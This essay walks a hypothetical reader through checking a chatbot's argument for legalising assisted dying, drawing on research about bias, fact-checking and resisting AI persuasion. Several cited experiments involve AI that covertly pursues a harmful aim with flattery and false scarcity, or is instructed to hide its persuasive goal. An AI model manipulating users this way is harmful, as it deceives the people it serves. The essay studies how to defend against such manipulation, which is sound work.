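> Where assisted dying is legal, nearly everyone who uses it does so to escape pain that doctors cannot relieve. Safeguards in those places have kept vulnerable people from being pressured into it. An adult of sound mind has the right to decide how her life ends. The law should therefore let doctors help terminally ill adults die.

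She leans against a change in the law. The table follows her confidence that the law should change, with invented figures.

| Step | Her confidence afterwards | Where the evidence for the step comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Record her view before reading | 40% | Older research |
| (She reads the argument) | 60% | |
| Separate factual from value premises | 55% | Older research on explaining policies |
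| Check the facts the conclusion depends on | 45% | Older research on websites and news |
| Try the value premise on another case | 45% | Philosophical practice, not experiments |
| Get the opposing case in a fresh conversation | 30% | Experiments with chatbots |
| Ask whether the same reasoning would convince her if it led the other way | 40% | Older research |
| Return to the question days later | 45% | Follow-ups of AI persuasion, not trials of the step |

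### Recording the view and taking the argument apart

People are bad at noticing that they have changed their minds. In 1973 George Goethals and Richard Reckman reported that school pupils who had changed their view on bussing (transporting children to other districts to integrate schools) remembered their old view as close to their new one. A reader who writes down how strongly she agrees, as a number, before reading an argument can see afterwards if four sentences have moved her by 20 points.

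Writing the number down could also make her cling to it. In a 1955 experiment by Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard, people who first wrote down their own answer to a simple visual question gave in less often to a group that unanimously gave the wrong answer. Sticking to their own answers helped because those answers were mostly right, but it would do harm if the first answer was a bad one.

Next she lists the premises. She thinks it 80% likely that people use assisted dying to escape pain, 55% likely that the safeguards work, and 85% likely that adults have a right to decide how they die. The conclusion depends on the safeguards working, so this argument should not make her more than 55% sure of it. The claim about pain matters little, because adults with that right could use it for other reasons.

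She then tries to explain how the safeguards would work, including who would ask the patient what, and how a doctor would find out that a son had been hinting about the cost of care. Philip Fernbach and colleagues tested this kind of explanation in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013). They asked Americans recruited online to rate their position on policies such as a flat tax or a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, explain step by step how the policy works, and rate their position again. People became less sure that they understood the policy, and their positions became slightly more moderate. Listing reasons for a position did not make it more moderate.

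Only half of that result has replicated. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) ran three preregistered replications, with 306, 405 and 343 people. Participants again reported less understanding after explaining a policy, but their positions were no more moderate. Steven Sloman, one of Fernbach's co-authors, later argued with Marc-Lluís Vives that explaining moderates people only on issues they judge by consequences, not on issues where they hold a value sacred. Many people hold such values about assisted dying. So this exercise will probably expose gaps in what the reader knows about safeguards, which is useful here, but it is unlikely to soften her position. None of these experiments used AI-generated arguments.

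### Checking the facts

She starts with the claim about pain. Oregon has allowed assisted dying since 1997, and its health authority publishes yearly reports on the concerns patients raised with their doctors. The chatbot's claim is wrong for Oregon, where about nine in ten patients mention losing their independence and only about three in ten mention pain or the fear of it.

This barely affects the conclusion, but it gives her what Jones's students lacked, a check on the assistant's reliability from outside the conversation. A chatbot that got an easily checked claim wrong deserves less trust on claims that are harder to check, such as the one about safeguards. The Oregon reports show that more than four in ten patients in recent years worried about being a burden. That isn't evidence that anyone pressured them, but a patient under pressure might not tell her doctor, so the reports cannot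 rule it out. She lowers her confidence to 45%.

The best-studied method for this step is lateral reading, which means leaving a page to check its author and claims against other sources. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew described it after watching professional fact-checkers, who judged unfamiliar websites faster and more accurately than historians and Stanford undergraduates. Wineburg and colleagues then had teachers give high school pupils six lessons on it. The 271 pupils in those classes improved more at judging online sources than 228 pupils in ordinary classes.

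Searching online can also make people more likely to believe a false news article, as Kevin Aslett and colleagues (2024) found in a series of experiments. In one, people who searched to evaluate a false article became about a fifth more likely to believe it. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sites, and copying an article's own phrases into the search box made such results more likely. Searching for Oregon's figures will therefore work better than searching for the chatbot's sentence.

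Those studies concern websites and news, and there is little evidence on AI arguments. Recchia and colleagues' participants became more confident in a model's wrong answers after they had the chance to check them online. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) lists prompts to check the evidence behind each argument as one idea that researchers still need to test.

### Trying the value premise elsewhere

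The premise that an adult of sound mind may decide how her life ends applies to healthy people too. The reader imagines a healthy woman of 30, grieving but competent, who asks a doctor for the same help. The reader would want the doctor to refuse, so she rejects the premise as the chatbot wrote it and accepts only a narrower one, that someone who is already dying may choose when to die.

The narrower premise still supports a law limited to the terminally ill, and her confidence stays at 45%. She has also found the argument's unstated premise, that this freedom matters more than the risk of somebody choosing death under pressure. Her uncertainty is about this premise, which figures from Oregon cannot settle.

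### The opposing case, and a mistake

She opens a new conversation and asks for the strongest case against assisted dying, without mentioning her view. The old conversation contains her doubts, and the model might simply agree with them. The reply, invented for this example, includes the claim that wherever assisted dying becomes legal, the law soon extends to people who are not dying. Her confidence falls to 30%.

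She applied the procedure unevenly here, spending half an hour checking claims that favoured a change in the law but accepting this one on sight because it suited her. Biased assimilation can lead to this mistake. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong* found the bias again when 662 people judged studies of violent video games. A reader who works harder at checking the study she rates lower will find more of its faults.

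Selective checking can badly distort a reader's judgment even if every check is honest. Suppose each side makes two claims, each of which would shift her odds by a factor of 1.5, and one claim on each side would fail a check. Her starting odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67.

all four claims checked: 0.67 × 1.5 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67, a probability of 40%

only the unwelcome claims checked: 0.67 × 1.5 ÷ 1.5² ≈ 0.44, a probability of 31%

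The evidence was evenly balanced, and she never accepted a claim that had failed a check. After ten such rounds she would be at about 1%.

Experiments with chatbots give this step some support. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), some people defended their own side against an AI that argued for the opposing side. They softened their position more than people who wrote an essay without AI, by a moderate 0.43 standard deviations, and also thought better of their opponents. Having people argue for the opposing side worked less well than the researchers had expected. These results favour getting the opposing case from somebody else over imagining it, although softening a position does not always improve it.

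*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) suggests that talking with an opposing chatbot before a discussion with other people can also help participants reconsider. This may not help people with the strongest views. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which had 336 participants, moderates seemed more open to persuasion, while some people with extreme views held firmly to them when the chatbot disagreed. The researchers based this on reading the conversations and present it as a hypothesis. *When the Shot Backfires* raises another problem, which is that people who see evidence for both sides together can pick the half they like. The reader in this example has just done much the same.

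### Swapping the conclusion

She now asks herself whether she would have accepted the sentence if it had said that wherever assisted dying becomes legal, the law stays limited to the dying. She would have looked that up at once, so she looks up the original claim too. Canada did extend its law in 2021 to people whose death was not reasonably foreseeable. Oregon still limits its law to patients with about six months to live. The claim holds for Canada but not for Oregon, so she goes back up to 40%.

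*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) is the classic test of this question. It reused the death penalty materials from 1979. Some participants were told to be as objective and unbiased as possible. Others were told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Telling participants to be objective had little effect, and they still favoured the study that supported their own side. Participants who considered the opposite showed no reliable bias, and their views did not polarise. A parallel experiment on judging personality gave a similar result.

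That is a striking difference for one sentence of instruction, but Lord, Lepper and Preston had only 150 participants across both experiments. Later uses of the technique show smaller effects. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people rated a supplier after seeing a high figure that tended to pull their ratings up. Considering the opposite lowered some ratings by about 0.3 standard deviations and left others unchanged. That task involves a different bias, so the result is weak evidence about political judgments, but it is a reason not to expect the technique to remove bias altogether.

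It is also unclear why the technique works. The review *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes the possibility that people with two answers in mind just average them. This would look like less bias, but it would be wrong whenever one side has the better case. The reader's move from 30% to 40% does not have this problem, because the question led her to look something up.

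A reader could make the test harder to fudge by having a chatbot write two made-up studies on safeguards, with the same method and opposite results, and then rating both herself. If her ratings differ, she should be able to say what she already knows that justifies the gap. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* gave British participants a similar pair of made-up studies, one finding that stricter regulation lowered carbon emissions and the other that it raised them. This let the researchers calculate a bias score for each person.

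### A few days later

Some of an AI's effect on opinion wears off. In Hackenburg and colleagues' British study of 707 issues, 36 to 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. The reader therefore waits, then writes down her confidence again before looking at her notes. She is at 45%, a difference of 5 points from last time. This is probably noise, so she treats it as no change.

Nobody seems to have tested whether such a delay improves judgment, but her notes let her see whether she has stopped accepting a premise or only forgotten it.

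### Warnings and training

Much of the recent research tests warnings shown before the conversation, which take less effort than a procedure. Telling people that they are talking to an AI has little effect, but telling them what the AI is trying to do has more. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports a July 2026 experiment in which 1,500 British adults each talked with a GPT-5.6 model about one of 60 policies. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice and by 13.1 among those who saw an AI label. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, who saw the label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the side it would take and the order to hide its aim. This group argued back more and liked the chatbot less, but were not significantly angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice, so they had not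 just stopped paying attention.

A general warning can work too. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, which has not yet been peer reviewed, tested a paragraph explaining that people can prompt language models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, one on housing policy with GPT-4.1 and one on 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, warnings cut the change in people's views by 48% (margin of error 37 to 60%), or about 2 points out of 100. Telling people which side the model would argue made no detectable further difference.

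Other warnings have been less effective, including those about slanted writing assistants, the announcement in *Just the Facts*, and DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings of partisan bias. The light-touch researchers suggest that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs than on political attitudes. That is plausible, since people can resist a policy argument by giving more weight to a competing value, but a specific fact about a steel frame is harder to dismiss.

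Psychological inoculation adds counterarguments to the warning. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* defines it as warning people that somebody may try to mislead them and either giving them a refutation in advance or having them write one. The warning may not be what makes inoculation work. Carey, Fogarty and colleagues gave Americans and Brazilians information about election security to protect them against false claims of fraud. In a further American experiment, they randomised whether the information came with a warning, and it worked best without one. These experiments did not involve AI, but the finding is consistent with the procedure described here, in which the reader spends time on facts and counterarguments.

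Help during the conversation had the largest effect. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from an AI that was secretly pursuing a harmful aim. In half of the conditions, an interface flagged manipulative tactics, such as flattery or false scarcity, and explained what the AI's aim might be. People with the interface moved 78% less towards that aim. In interviews, 12 users of an early version found short tags under each message useful but barely read a detailed side panel, which suggests that a seven-step checklist may also go mostly unread.

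The effects of training may last longer than those of a warning, though researchers have barely tested this. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe a game they built in which players take the part of a language model and go through the stages of its training. Their 274 American participants either played the game or watched a video on the history of AI. A chatbot then asked them for a charity donation, tried to get money from them without stating a cause, or steered them towards a hotel. The players' odds of being persuaded were 42% lower than the video group's, so if half of the video group had been persuaded, about 37% of the players would have been. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from a 66% reduction in the odds to almost none. The chatbot made its attempt in the same session, so the study didn't test whether the effect lasts, and none of the tasks was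 political.

### What the checking costs

The reader has spent about an hour on four sentences. A chatbot as talkative as the one that beat the champion debaters would have presented her with about 37 claims, which would take nearly two hours to check at three minutes each. At that rate, she would have to check only what the conclusion depends on. Asking for a short answer also helps, because it will usually contain fewer claims.

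Misplaced distrust is harder to measure. A warning that halves a chatbot's influence leaves people worse off when the chatbot's evidence is good. The transparency experiment estimated a reduction in influence on all 60 issues, which looks more like people discounting the AI's arguments in general than picking out the weak ones. But some of that uniformity comes from the statistical method, which pulls the issues' estimates towards each other. Everyone in Smith and colleagues' experiment faced a manipulative AI, so the experiment couldn't measure mistaken distrust of an honest one. Fan and colleagues' players were less likely to pay either the charity or the swindler, although those who did pay gave the charity more and the swindler less than those who paid in the video group.

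Somewhat reassuringly, the light-touch warning lowered general trust in AI by less than 1 point out of 100, which is within the margin of error. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 33 inoculation experiments with 37,075 people, in which training improved their ability to tell reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. That evidence comes mainly from static posts and headlines. In a proper test for chatbots, people would receive the same warning and then hear either a sound argument or a misleading one. The warning would succeed only if it widened the gap between how people judged the two kinds of argument.

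The procedure could also make biased readers more skilled at defending what they already believe. Taber and Lodge's most knowledgeable students were the most one-sided, and Dan Kahan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave 1,111 Americans a table of results that was easy to misread. People who were good with numbers read the table more accurately than others when it was about a skin cream. When the same figures were about gun control, they did so mainly if the correct reading suited their politics. Later studies have found mixed evidence that ability makes this bias worse. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who enjoy effortful thinking resisted persuasion best, but the questions had right answers and weren't tied to a political party.

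Someone who wants to keep her view will treat each premise on a list as something to attack, and a chatbot will supply objections to every one. The reader can guard against this by deciding, before she knows the results, to check the one claim that each side's case depends on most and to spend the same time on both. If she had done this, she would have looked up Canada and Oregon before her confidence fell to 30%.
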